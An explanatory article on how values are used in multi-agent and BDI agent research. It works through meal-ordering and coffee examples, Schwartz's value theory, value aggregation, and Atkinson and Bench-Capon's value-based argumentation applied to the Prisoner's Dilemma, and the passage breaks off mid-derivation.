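# Values in multi-agent systems: guiding one agent's choices and settling disputes among many

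## What values are in agent systems, and the two jobs they are given

A software agent is a program that selects its own actions within limits set by its designers. In a multi-agent system, several such programs, often alongside people, affect each other's results. Since the early 2000s, a branch of research on these systems has worked with values, which are abstract standards, such as health, privacy or equality, that people use to judge actions and outcomes. Researchers give values two jobs: providing a single agent with reasons to choose one action over another, and helping parties with different priorities to argue, bargain or settle on rules.

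Choosing dinner can involve both jobs, guiding one agent's choices and settling disputes among many. Suppose an assistant program orders an evening meal for a woman who lives alone, and the menu offers salmon, lentil soup and pizza. Salmon is the healthiest and most expensive, soup is the cheapest and least enjoyable, and pizza is the most enjoyable and least healthy. She puts health first, so the assistant orders salmon, or soup if the salmon has run out. The hard questions in building such a program are all about her, such as how it learns her ranking and how large a saving should outweigh a small loss of health.

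The same assistant might instead serve a household of three, in which the mother puts health first, the father cost and the daughter pleasure. They agree on every fact about the three dishes. The assistant can immediately work out what each of them would choose alone, but those choices do not determine what it should order for the household.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Writers in this field often use the word "value" without defining it. According to Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, most of those who do define it settle on something close to "abstract principles that guide behaviour". In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1994) defines values more fully as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a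 person or group. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Programmers also use "value" in a different sense, for the numerical payoff of an action. An action promotes a value in Schwartz's sense when it makes things better by the standard that value sets, and demotes it when it makes them worse. A value system is a set of values together with the order or weights that one person or group gives them.

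Agent researchers distinguish values from goals, although Schwartz calls values a kind of goal. For these researchers, a goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants to bring about or keep, such as having dinner on the table by seven. An agent can reach a goal and be done with it, but it never finishes pursuing a value such as health. Morgan and Wyner report a scheme by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon that sorts goals into four types: making a false statement about the world true, making a true one false, keeping a true one true, and keeping a false one false.

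A preference ranks particular options, and a value can explain the ranking. Morgan and Wyner give the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges. The reason may be taste, which matters more to that person than having apples as such. If the assistant knows that the woman puts health first, it can infer a good deal about what she would choose from a menu of curry and salad, but it can infer little from her preference for salmon over pizza.

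Norms are shared rules about what agents must, may or must not do, often with a sanction attached. Schwartz (2022) points out that norms, unlike values, usually concern specific actions or situations. "No takeaway above thirty pounds on a weeknight" is a norm, and the daughter can obey it without caring about cost. Morgan and Wyner add that nobody who designs a norm can foresee every case, so an agent may sometimes need a way to break one, and its values can give it grounds for deciding when.

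None of these definitions enables a program to recognise fairness. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a taxonomy, a branching graph with abstract labels such as "fairness" at the top, checkable properties at the bottom, and a measure of importance on every node. In their example, a community whose members help each other could define fairness as nobody asking for help more than 125 per cent as often as they have given it, which a program can check. Another community could reasonably choose a different figure or a different test, and much of the later argument about values in agent systems is about who gets to translate the labels into tests.

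Many agents in this literature are BDI agents, short for belief, desire and intention, a design that grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. The agent has beliefs about the world (the fridge is empty), desires (have dinner by seven) and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. It usually chooses its actions from a library of plans that programmers have written in advance, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. When a goal comes up, the agent finds the plans that fit its current beliefs, commits to one and carries it out step by step, reconsidering if its beliefs change. Often several plans fit, and the basic design doesn't specify how to choose among them. A simple implementation takes the first on the list, but an agent can use values to choose instead.

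### Schwartz's ten values and what agent researchers do with them

Researchers who want an existing list of values tend to use Schwartz's. Morgan and Wyner found no article in their sample that used an alternative such as Moral Foundations Theory. Schwartz derived ten broad values from needs he believes every society faces: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need for groups to survive and run smoothly. Conformity, for example, meets any group's need for its members to restrain impulses that would hurt others.

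| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Openness to change |
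| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |

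The rows follow the order of Schwartz's circle of values, so security, in the bottom row, is next to power, in the top row. Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so a person can usually pursue both with the same act. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone bent on personal success will often neglect people who need help, and tradition conflicts with stimulation because someone devoted to inherited customs has less room for novelty. Schwartz thinks of the motives as shading into one another around the whole circle, so the division into ten values is partly a convenience.

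The evidence for the circle is broad but skewed toward educated people. Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators collected 97 samples in 44 countries, in which 25,863 people rated 56 specific values from 7 (of supreme importance) down to −1 (opposed to their own values). Teachers and university students made up 83 of those samples, and Schwartz restricts the test to literate contemporary cultures. In a later overview, *Basic Human Values*, he reports support for the structure from 67 nations, and says that no eleventh basic value emerged when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked. On this account, people differ a great deal in which values they put first, but the pattern of conflict and support among the values stays much the same. If that is right, two people can each understand what the other is giving up and still choose differently.

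Agent researchers mostly keep Schwartz's idea that values are standards that carry over from one situation to the next and have an order of importance, though Morgan and Wyner note that many frameworks order their values without mentioning him. They mostly drop his claim that values are tied to feeling, which is of little help to a reasoning program. Many also use only a few of his ten values, a more serious loss because it also discards the relations between values around his circle. A program that adds up scores for benevolence and universalism, for example, may count much the same motive twice. Morgan and Wyner name two exceptions, one by Karanik and colleagues and one by Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, that use all ten values and let related values alter each other's effect on a decision.

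Another, less obvious departure from Schwartz is that many agent frameworks give the agent a strict ranking of values. Schwartz deliberately had his respondents rate each value separately, because ranking forces a sharp preference between every pair of values, whereas people making ordinary choices are only loosely aware that their values conflict. Other frameworks allow a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, or use numerical weights, which are closer to what his survey measured.

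The list also has critics inside the field. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call the theory a good starting point but find its values too abstract to connect directly with behaviour. Osman and d'Inverno object to any fixed list because it may not suit the setting and leaves no room for values to change. The dinner case partly supports these criticisms, since pleasure has an obvious place on the circle but health and cost do not.

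### What the research covers

Morgan and Wyner, computer scientists at Swansea University, surveyed this work in a systematic review whose newest reference dates from March 2025. Two of their five research questions correspond to the two jobs: "How are values associated with goals to create a 'motivated agent'?" and "How are values used in dialogues between parties?"

Morgan and Wyner searched three databases (Web of Science, ScienceDirect and Scopus) for the phrases "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", combined with terms for AI, for methods such as logic and for outcomes such as action, dialogue or negotiation. They accepted open-access computer science articles in English from 2000 onwards and kept 37 of 361 records. They then picked 20 of 38 papers by hand from two workshops, which brought the total to 57. Sixteen of these come from one workshop series, Value Engineering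 in AI (VALE), which began in 2023 according to VALE 2025's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* (2025). The next largest source, the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, supplied six. Morgan and Wyner recognise that the founding of VALE partly explains the jump in publications they see in 2023.

On the first question, Morgan and Wyner found that authors connect values to goals mainly through promotion. At each step, the agent compares the available actions by the values they promote or demote. They illustrate this with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version of an old puzzle, in which a farmer has to get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. The farmer values progress, keeping the animals happy and keeping the seeds, and by choosing well at each crossing may get everything home without ever representing that outcome as a goal. The risk is that an agent choosing this way may reject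 a necessary step because it looks bad. In the puzzle's usual form, the boat holds one item at a time, and the farmer must at some point bring the chicken back, which looks like a step away from progress. An agent that represents the goal explicitly can accept a bad step for the sake of a later good one. Morgan and Wyner think the field still has work to do on the link between values and goals.

Morgan and Wyner's classification also distinguishes explicit from implicit values. An explicit design has a symbol for each value, or a function that scores a situation by it. A model of school admissions by Arias and colleagues has an implicit value. Its designers wanted greater equality, and the results may show it, but the program contains only conditions such as whether a pupil has a disability or has passed a grade threshold. The classification's entries include 49 articles with explicit values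 and four with implicit ones. The distinction matters especially for the second job, settling disputes, because a program with no representation of equality cannot cite it in an argument or weigh it against someone else's priority.

Sixteen of the 57 articles discuss values in dialogue (the number of VALE papers is also 16, by coincidence). Neither this proportion nor the majority for explicit values is a safe guide to the wider field. "Value-based argumentation" was one of the two phrases that could qualify an article from the databases for inclusion, which favours work on disputes. The authors also chose to study systems that reason with explicit rules and formal representations, and excluded those that learn their behaviour from data, so a majority for explicit values was almost certain.

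More importantly, the search missed researchers who work on the same problems under other names, such as value alignment, preference or norm synthesis. Morgan and Wyner say they excluded a notable body of work on arguments ranked by preference because it does not mention values. Their references also lack three papers that Osman and d'Inverno cite: Cranefield and colleagues (2017) on choosing plans in BDI agents, Montes and Sierra (2021) on designing norms to serve values, and Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022) on combining the value systems of several people. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) covers 172 articles under the label of value alignment alone.

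### Why reasonable people can still disagree

The household has made no mistake, since even fully rational people with complete information may go on disagreeing. John Searle argued in *Rationality in Action* (2001) that this is because they can hold conflicting values that are each reasonable to hold. Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law and rhetoric, observed that the parties to a lawsuit appeal to different values, and that the judge is guided by the values the legislature seeks to protect. Bench-Capon took from Perelman the idea of an audience, which is whoever judges the arguments, and gave each audience its own ordering of values. In the resulting value-based argumentation frameworks, an argument may succeed with one audience and fail with another.

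This does not mean that all rankings are equally good or that most disputes are about values. The father may believe that soup is as healthy as salmon. If so, a nutrition table could change his mind. People may also share a value but disagree about what it requires. In an example from Tzeng and Dignum, two people both want what is good for the community, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs and the other opposes it because of the pollution. More information or a clearer definition might narrow disputes like these, but neither will help the mother and father if they already have the facts right, mean the same thing by health and by cost, and rank the two differently.

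Running its one-person method three times would not solve the assistant's problem either. Suppose each member of the household judges the dishes only by their first value. The mother and daughter prefer salmon to soup, the mother and father prefer soup to pizza, and the father and daughter prefer pizza to salmon. Whichever dish the assistant orders, two of the three people would prefer the same other dish. Adding up each dish's places in the three rankings gives a tie. The assistant could break the tie by giving extra weight to whoever pays or whoever minds most, but it would then be deciding whose values count, and it cannot work that out from the rankings, however accurate they are. Tzeng and Dignum therefore describe reconciling values as "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem".

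Research has largely divided along this line. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) observes that research on individual agents tends to focus on how the agent makes decisions, while research on multi-agent systems focuses on norms. A group's value system can be computed from those of its members, which is called value aggregation, or the members can argue and negotiate until they agree on one. Neither method requires members to change their personal values. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a member may keep a value system that conflicts with the group's, and may leave for a group that fits better if the conflict is bad enough.

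## A meal-ordering robot that chooses plans by its user's values

A robot that serves only one person still needs a way to choose plans that fit that person's values, though it does not have to settle whose values count. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly user. Cranefield and colleagues note that taking the first suitable plan on a list works well enough when all of an agent's goals concern one kind of situation. A companion robot has many unrelated tasks, and they want its decisions to be consistent across them. In their example, a man who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday but can still walk to the shop for it instead of driving, so health affects how he travels even when it doesn't determine what he eats.

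### The menu as a tree

Cranefield and colleagues use two trees. The value tree has the robot's own main value, supporting its user, at the top. The next level has three of Schwartz's wider groups of values (self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence). Below those, the four concrete values are following the user's decision (labelled "desire" in the calculations), health, wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value leads to a goal, respectively serving a meal that is desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable.

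The goal-plan tree lists the plans that would achieve each of the robot's goals, and the steps in each plan. To achieve a goal, the robot picks one plan and must complete all its steps. Feeding the user takes three steps: choosing a meal, preparing it and having the user eat it. The choices are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local firm within walking distance, and pizza from a multinational that Cranefield and colleagues call "evil". The multinational is cheaper than the local firm but less sustainable.

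The programmer marks plans with their effects on the four values. Choosing either pizza adds 20 to desire, for example, and eating it takes 5 from health. Collecting the local pizza costs 20 in wealth. A walk to the shop adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, but it requires good weather, and driving adds only 7 to sustainability. The robot has to choose the meal before it knows the weather, so it assumes a 50 per cent chance of each and takes the average. Adding up the effects along each path gives these totals:

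| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

The robot needs these totals because the effects come at different steps. When it chooses the meal, the only marks are for desire, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would order pizza every night and face the bad effects later. Cranefield and colleagues therefore have it compare whole paths through the tree.

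### Targets, states and current importance

Each value v has a fixed target, T(v), and a state, S(v), which measures how well the value is currently satisfied. States decay over time, so the state of a value that nobody has served for a while falls further below its target. Cranefield and colleagues leave the rate of decay open but apply the same decay function to every concrete value. An abstract value decays if all the values under it do.

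The current importance of a value is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)).

The salience term, sal(v, g), is the relevance of value v to the robot's current goal g, and the designer supplies it. If sustainability has zero salience for meals, the robot ignores it when ordering dinner, no matter how badly the user has neglected it.

The function f converts a shortfall into urgency. Designers may choose any function, and Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = (max(x, 0))². Taking the maximum of x and zero gives no urgency to a value at or above its target, and squaring gives much more weight to the most neglected values. With a target of 100, raising a state from 20 to 40 cuts its squared shortfall by 2,800, from 6,400 to 3,600, while raising another state from 80 to 100 cuts its squared shortfall by only 400.

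For each path through the tree, the robot adds the path's effects to the current states, calculates how important each of the four values would still be after the meal, and adds up the results. It chooses the path with the lowest total, which leaves the least unmet need.

### Two dinners worked through

Suppose all four targets are 100 and all saliences are 1. A woman has gone without her favourite food for weeks, so her desire is at 20. Her health is at 80, her wealth at 110 and her sustainability at 50. Local pizza would change the four values to 40, 77, 90 and 58.5, leaving shortfalls of 60, 23, 10 and 41.5, whose squares add up to about 5,951. A frozen meal would change the values to 30, 90, 103 and 65, for a higher total of 6,225, so the robot orders the pizza.

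Now swap two of the numbers, so that her desire is at 80 and her health is at 20. The same menu gives a different result:

| Meal | Total when desire is at 20 and health at 80 | Total when desire is at 80 and health at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | **5,951** | 8,711 |
| "Evil" pizza | 7,250 | 10,250 |
| Frozen meal | 6,225 | **6,225** |
| Toast | 7,425 | 9,225 |

Each choice the robot makes also affects its next one. After the local pizza, the woman in the first case has states of 40, 77, 90 and 58.5. Leaving decay aside, the frozen meal now wins, at 3,660 to 4,265. A robot with a fixed ranking that put pleasure first would order pizza every night, whereas this one alternates as needs build up and subside. This fits Schwartz's view, as summarised in i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022), that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times.

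### The published results

Cranefield and colleagues implemented the method for Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. A programmer marks a goal for value-based reasoning, and a compiler turns the tree under it into a set of constraints. When the goal comes up, the agent calls an external solver, which returns the best path. An extra condition on each plan makes the agent follow that path. The meal problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and the solver took 0.23 seconds on average over ten runs. That is fast enough for ordering a meal, but they tested only this one small scenario and left larger ones to future work.

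The paper's main example does not match its formula. The paper lists the states as 110, 50, 80 and 20, apparently for desire, health, wealth and sustainability in that order, and reports that the solver chose local pizza. With those states, local pizza totals 9,521, while the frozen meal has a lower, and so better, total of 6,554. Desire is already above its target, so the extra pleasure of pizza brings no benefit. Local pizza wins in only one of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers to the four values, with desire at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, as in the first dinner above. Most likely, the published list has the numbers in a different order from the one assumed here.

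Cranefield and colleagues also report that the frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important, and that toast wins when wealth overrides everything else. The formula gives both results. They also claim that "evil" pizza wins when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter, but under the formula this is true only if the user also cares a good deal more about desire than about health. "Evil" pizza is cheaper than local pizza, but its only advantage over the frozen meal is 10 extra points of desire. It is 15 points worse for health and costs 3 points more, so caring more about wealth does not help it beat the frozen meal.

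### Explaining a choice by the values behind it

Cranefield and colleagues expected values to make a robot's decisions easier to explain, but left the mechanism for later. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022), which summarizes a longer 2021 paper, describes such a mechanism. It builds on Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their actions by their beliefs, desires and "valuings", his term for positive or negative feelings about an action or its outcome.

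In the running example, Jo, a visiting academic, wants coffee. The kitchen has bad coffee, which is free but requires a staff card. His colleague Ann has good coffee in her office, available only if she is there. A shop sells very good coffee at a high price. The programmer marks each option with its quality, cost and distance, much as in the meal tree. If Jo asks why the agent went to the shop, it goes back to the point where it chose and collects three things: what made the shop possible (it had money), what ruled out other options (Ann was out), and a preference for the shop over any option that was still open (the kitchen). It can also mention its goal, any step it had to take to make a later one possible, and anything it tried without success.

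The meal robot could similarly answer that it had all four meals available and preferred local pizza because the user enjoys it more than a frozen meal. But this leaves out the deciding fact that she had gone without for weeks. If the robot reports only its preferences, she will hear that it preferred pizza on Monday and a frozen meal on Tuesday, and she may reasonably conclude that it is picking at random. Cranefield and colleagues hoped that stable values would let users predict the robot, but she would also need to know the current states.

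In Winikoff and colleagues' first study, 109 participants recruited online read about the coffee scenario, saw the agent make one of three choices, and ranked five explanations of it. One of the two most popular explanations combined valuings with beliefs, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money". The other compared the options concretely, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Both ranked above beliefs alone and above an older method that gave the agent's goal and the beliefs that had enabled its action. "This is the best possible coffee available" on its own mostly came last, except among participants who had seen the agent go to the shop, for whom it was a good explanation.

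*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different scenario, in which a phone assistant buys its owner a bus ticket home although the owner usually walks or cycles. Participants, many of them recruited through university lectures and mailing lists, again ranked five explanations, and they liked valuings with beliefs best. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that participants would prefer an explanation by about eleven, while beliefs a little more than doubled them and desires raised them by 72 per cent. Mentioning that one step was needed for another lowered the odds by 69 per cent, but only the longest explanation mentioned this, so people may have been reacting to its length.

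Both studies measured which wording people preferred, so they don't show that people trust a robot more when it explains itself. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) showed participants six decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received none, and a third received contrastive explanations, which answer "why did you do this instead of that?" and leave out anything irrelevant to the difference. In the coffee scenario, a full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts, while a contrastive explanation of why it didn't fetch a colleague's card has two: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

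Winikoff analysed 104 responses. For the pancake robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. Neither type led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. A user would most need an explanation when a robot had chosen badly, but the study doesn't show whether one would help her notice, because Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy.

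### What the sum hides

The sum allows a gain in one value to offset a loss in another, without limit. Suppose the woman's desire is at 0, her health at 40, her wealth at 110 and her sustainability at 100. Local pizza gives a sum of 10,469 and the frozen meal gives 10,600. The robot chooses the lower sum, so it orders the pizza and lowers her health to 37 when it could have raised it to 50. A doctor might want a minimum level of health that no amount of pleasure could override. Squaring the shortfalls makes a loss of health count for more as health gets worse, but it never rules the loss out. A programmer who wants a minimum has to add it separately, for instance as a condition that rules out pizza whenever health is below 50.

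A total also does not show which needs are unmet. In the table of two dinners, the frozen meal scores 6,225 both times, but it leaves the woman at 30 for desire in one case and 30 for health in the other.

The sum also treats the four values as unrelated. Cranefield and colleagues ask designers to choose numbers so that two conflicting values are never important at the same time, but the formula does not enforce this. *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik and colleagues, 2024) builds the relations between Schwartz's values into the calculation.

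Karanik and colleagues use a non-additive measure, which gives a weight to every combination of values as well as to each value alone. A pair's weight can be less than the sum of its members' weights if the values overlap, or more if they reinforce each other. A formula called the Choquet integral then uses these weights to combine an act's scores on the values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act scores 0.9 for benevolence and 0.6 for universalism, and that each value has a weight of 0.4. A weighted sum gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Because the two values have similar motives, a designer might give the pair a weight of only 0.5. The Choquet integral multiplies the 0.6 that both values reach by the pair's weight, which gives 0.30, and the remaining 0.3 for benevolence by that value's own weight, which gives 0.12. The total is 0.42, lower than the weighted sum because the similar motives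 are no longer counted almost twice.

This corrects a fault in the weighted sum but requires many more numbers. A weighted sum of ten values needs ten weights, while a fully general measure needs 1,022, one for each combination of values except the empty set and the full set, whose weights are fixed. No user could supply all of these, which is a good reason to start from a theory such as Schwartz's. Karanik and colleagues illustrated their model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. The game makes it easy to compute how well a decision fits a value system, but it offers no evidence that people weigh overlapping values this way.

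### Where the numbers come from

Cranefield and colleagues take the effects, targets and saliences as given, and their results depend heavily on them. In the first dinner, local pizza won by 5,951 to 6,225. If the programmer had marked the frozen lasagne as adding 12 to desire instead of 10, it would have won by about two points, and few people could say which number is right. Raising the salience of health from 1 to 1.7 would also have made it win.

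The common scale is even harder to justify. Money in the bank is a reasonable measure of wealth, as Cranefield and colleagues suggest, but desire and sustainability have no obvious unit. The sum treats 20 points of desire as equal to 20 points of sustainability only because someone put both on a scale with a target of 100.

Newer work obtains the numbers in other ways. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a household agent whose priorities also change with its condition, so that when exhausted it sleeps before pursuing achievement. Its designers used language models to score how much an action gains for each value. They checked the scores by having 13 people judge pairs of the agents' behaviours, a small sample for validating a scale. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026)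 infers value systems from preferences and behaviour, a method that a later section covers.

In *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, López-García, Criado and Such (2026) argue that any fixed set of weights introduces the bias of whoever chose it. They let the weights vary over a range, so each action has a lowest and a highest possible score. They also represent the values as fuzzy numbers, which spread a vague judgement over a range instead of fixing it at a point.

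Suppose that, for the first dinner, each salience can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, as long as the four add up to 4. The total then ranges from about 3,605 to 8,298 for local pizza and from about 3,213 to 9,238 for the frozen meal. Lower totals are better, so the frozen meal has both the best and the worst possible result, and the ranges alone don't determine which meal to order. López-García and colleagues let the people involved choose how to combine such results into a ranking. Using ranges reflects the uncertainty about the saliences better than fixed values do, but somebody still has to set the range and choose the ranking rule.

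### When a second person sits down to eat

Suppose the woman's brother comes to dinner and the robot can order only one dish. She has the states from the first case, with desire at 20, and he has those from the second, with health at 20. The robot has no rule for weighing his needs against hers, because its value tree begins with supporting "the user" and every target and state in the formula belongs to her. Cranefield and colleagues leave decisions involving several agents to future work.

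One fix is to add the two people's totals. The frozen meal then wins by 12,450 to 14,663 for local pizza, and she goes without her pizza for the sake of his health. That may be the right decision, but adding the totals is fair only if a point of her desire is worth the same as a point of his health. A designer can adjust the scales for one person until the robot's choices suit her, but her approval doesn't show how her points compare with her brother's.

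Adding the totals would also reward exaggeration. If she set her target for desire at 220 instead of 100, her shortfall would be so large that the robot would order local pizza for both her and her brother. She has little reason to misstate her targets when she eats alone, because she would only get dinners that suit her less well.

The robot could instead try to keep the worse-off diner's total as low as possible. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* presents a method that covers both ideas, ranging from a utilitarian principle that maximises total utility to an egalitarian one that maximises fairness. The decision-maker chooses which principle to use.

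## Two economic games: choosing by one's own values when others affect the outcome

The meal robot has to allow for the weather, but nobody else's decisions affect what its user ends up eating. In many other situations, the outcome depends on other people's decisions, as when someone makes an offer that the other side can reject, or a driver pulls out at a junction and relies on other drivers to wait. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, have worked since the mid-2000s on how an agent can choose by its own values in such situations, and in 2018 they tried their method on two games from experimental economics.

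### An argument for acting, and seventeen ways to question it

Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat a decision as an argument that stands until someone raises a good objection to it. In *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) call this presumptive justification, building on the work of Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument. In one of Walton's schemes, an agent ought to do an action if it is enough to achieve the agent's goal. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in a review chapter, *Value-based Argumentation*, this scheme gives no grounds for choosing between two actions that would both achieve the goal. Their own scheme adds a value: in circumstances R, the agent should do action A, which will lead to new circumstances S, achieve goal G and promote value V.

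In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) give the example of someone who walks into a bar on a hot day. She is thirsty (R), so she should drink a pint of lager (A). She will then have had a drink (S) and will no longer be thirsty (G), which will make her happier (V). The goal and the value are separate because one goal can serve different values. For someone dangerously dehydrated, quenching thirst serves survival, and water would be a better choice than lager.

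Each part of the argument is open to challenge. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, list seventeen critical questions, which belong to three stages of reasoning:

| Stage | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Would the action have these consequences? Would they achieve the goal? Would the goal promote the value? Are the circumstances, the action, the consequences and the goal each possible? Is the value a legitimate one? |
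| Establishing the facts | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? Will the other agents play their part? |
| Choosing an action | Is there another way to get the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that demotes the same value, or another one? Does it promote some other value as well? Does it rule out an action that would promote some other value? |

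People who agree on everything in the first two rows may still disagree about the third if they rank their values differently. The agent decides which arguments to accept by putting them into a value-based argumentation framework, which the next section explains.

### A model that generates the arguments

Until 2007, people using the scheme had to think up the arguments and objections themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon wanted a program to find them, so they adapted a model by Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek called an action-based alternating transition system, or AATS. It consists of:

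- a set of possible states, one of which is the starting state, and the basic facts that are true in each;
- a set of agents, the actions each one can take, and the states in which each action is available;
- a function that takes a state and a joint action and gives the next state.

A joint action is what all the agents do at one moment, whether or not they are cooperating. Atkinson and Bench-Capon created the AATS+V by adding a set of values and a second function, which labels each transition as promoting a value (+), demoting it (−) or leaving it unaffected (=). If a transition out of the current state promotes a value, the program has an argument for the agent's part in that transition. It finds objections in a similar way, for example by checking whether the same transition demotes a value.

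*States, goals and values* takes an example from Wooldridge and van der Hoek in which an eastbound and a westbound train run on separate circular tracks that pass through one narrow tunnel. Each train can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter or inside, which gives nine states. Each can move or stay, which gives four joint actions. Moving promotes progress, and a crash demotes safety. When both trains are waiting, the argument for the eastbound train to move is that it would make progress. The objection is that they will crash if the westbound train moves too. If both trains rank safety above progress, neither will ever enter the tunnel.

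The original scheme also looks only one step ahead. This was enough for the farmer with the dog, the chicken and the seeds. He was willing to bring the chicken back because Atkinson and Bench-Capon treated rowing something back as a smaller setback than returning to an earlier state. For problems that need more foresight, their paper *Taking the Long View* (2014) extends the scheme to longer-term consequences.

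### Why the 2007 version had to guess other agents' values

The eastbound train can overcome the objection only by showing that the westbound train will stay where it is. In the 2007 version, it must work through the whole scheme again from the westbound train's point of view, using that train's beliefs, values and ranking of those values. It must also work out what the westbound train believes about the eastbound one. If there are several other agents, it has to make many more assumptions.

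In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2018) concede that such assumptions are often hard to justify, and that agents who expect others to be like themselves tend to do badly. They attribute the difficulty to the earlier arguments being for joint actions. For example, "I should enter the tunnel while you wait" is an argument for what both agents should do, but the agent making it controls only its own action.

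Their solution is to argue for the agent's own action and to consider every joint action that contains it. The agent gives each of its values a weight. The utility of a joint action, u(j), is the sum of those weights, each multiplied by how far the joint action promotes or demotes that value. The expected utility of the agent's own action A is then

EU(A) = prob(j₀) × u(j₀) + (1 − prob(j₀)) × u(j_w),

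where j₀ is the joint action the agent hopes for and j_w is the worst one that could result from A.

If A can lead to only two outcomes, the formula gives the exact expected utility. If A can lead to more, the formula gives a lower bound, and an agent that compares lower bounds can choose the worse action. Suppose two actions each have a 50% chance of the hoped-for outcome, worth 10. Otherwise, the cautious action always gives 0, while the other action gives either 8 (with an overall probability of 49%) or −10 (1%). The formula gives 5 for the cautious action and 0 for the other, although the other's true expected utility is about 8.8.

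The number of joint actions grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024. But an agent usually needs to know only which outcomes its own action could lead to, and it can treat everyone else as a single opponent. For example, if a majority has to accept an offer, it doesn't matter who is in the majority. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that the voting rule still affects the odds. If one person in six rejects a fair offer and five people decide independently, the offer has about a 96 per cent chance of winning a majority but a 40 per cent chance of unanimous acceptance.

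### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose only once, and neither knows whether the other will cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who wants only money should defect, because she gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In experiments, people do not always defect.

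Atkinson and Bench-Capon suppose that a player may also care about the other player's money. They measure each payoff against the 1 that both players get from mutual defection, since a player can always secure at least that much by defecting. If her own money has a weight of 1 and the other player's has a weight of w, the four outcomes are worth the following to her:

| Her action | The other cooperates | The other defects |
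|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2w | 4w − 1 |
| Defect | 4 − w | 0 |

For example, if she cooperates and the other defects, she ends up 1 below the baseline and the other ends up 4 above it. If p is the chance that the other cooperates, her expected utilities are

EU(cooperate) = p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1) = (4w − 1) + p(3 − 2w)

EU(defect) = p(4 − w).

Setting these equal gives 4w − 1 = p(1 + w), so the two actions are equally good when

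p = (4w − 1) / (1 + w).

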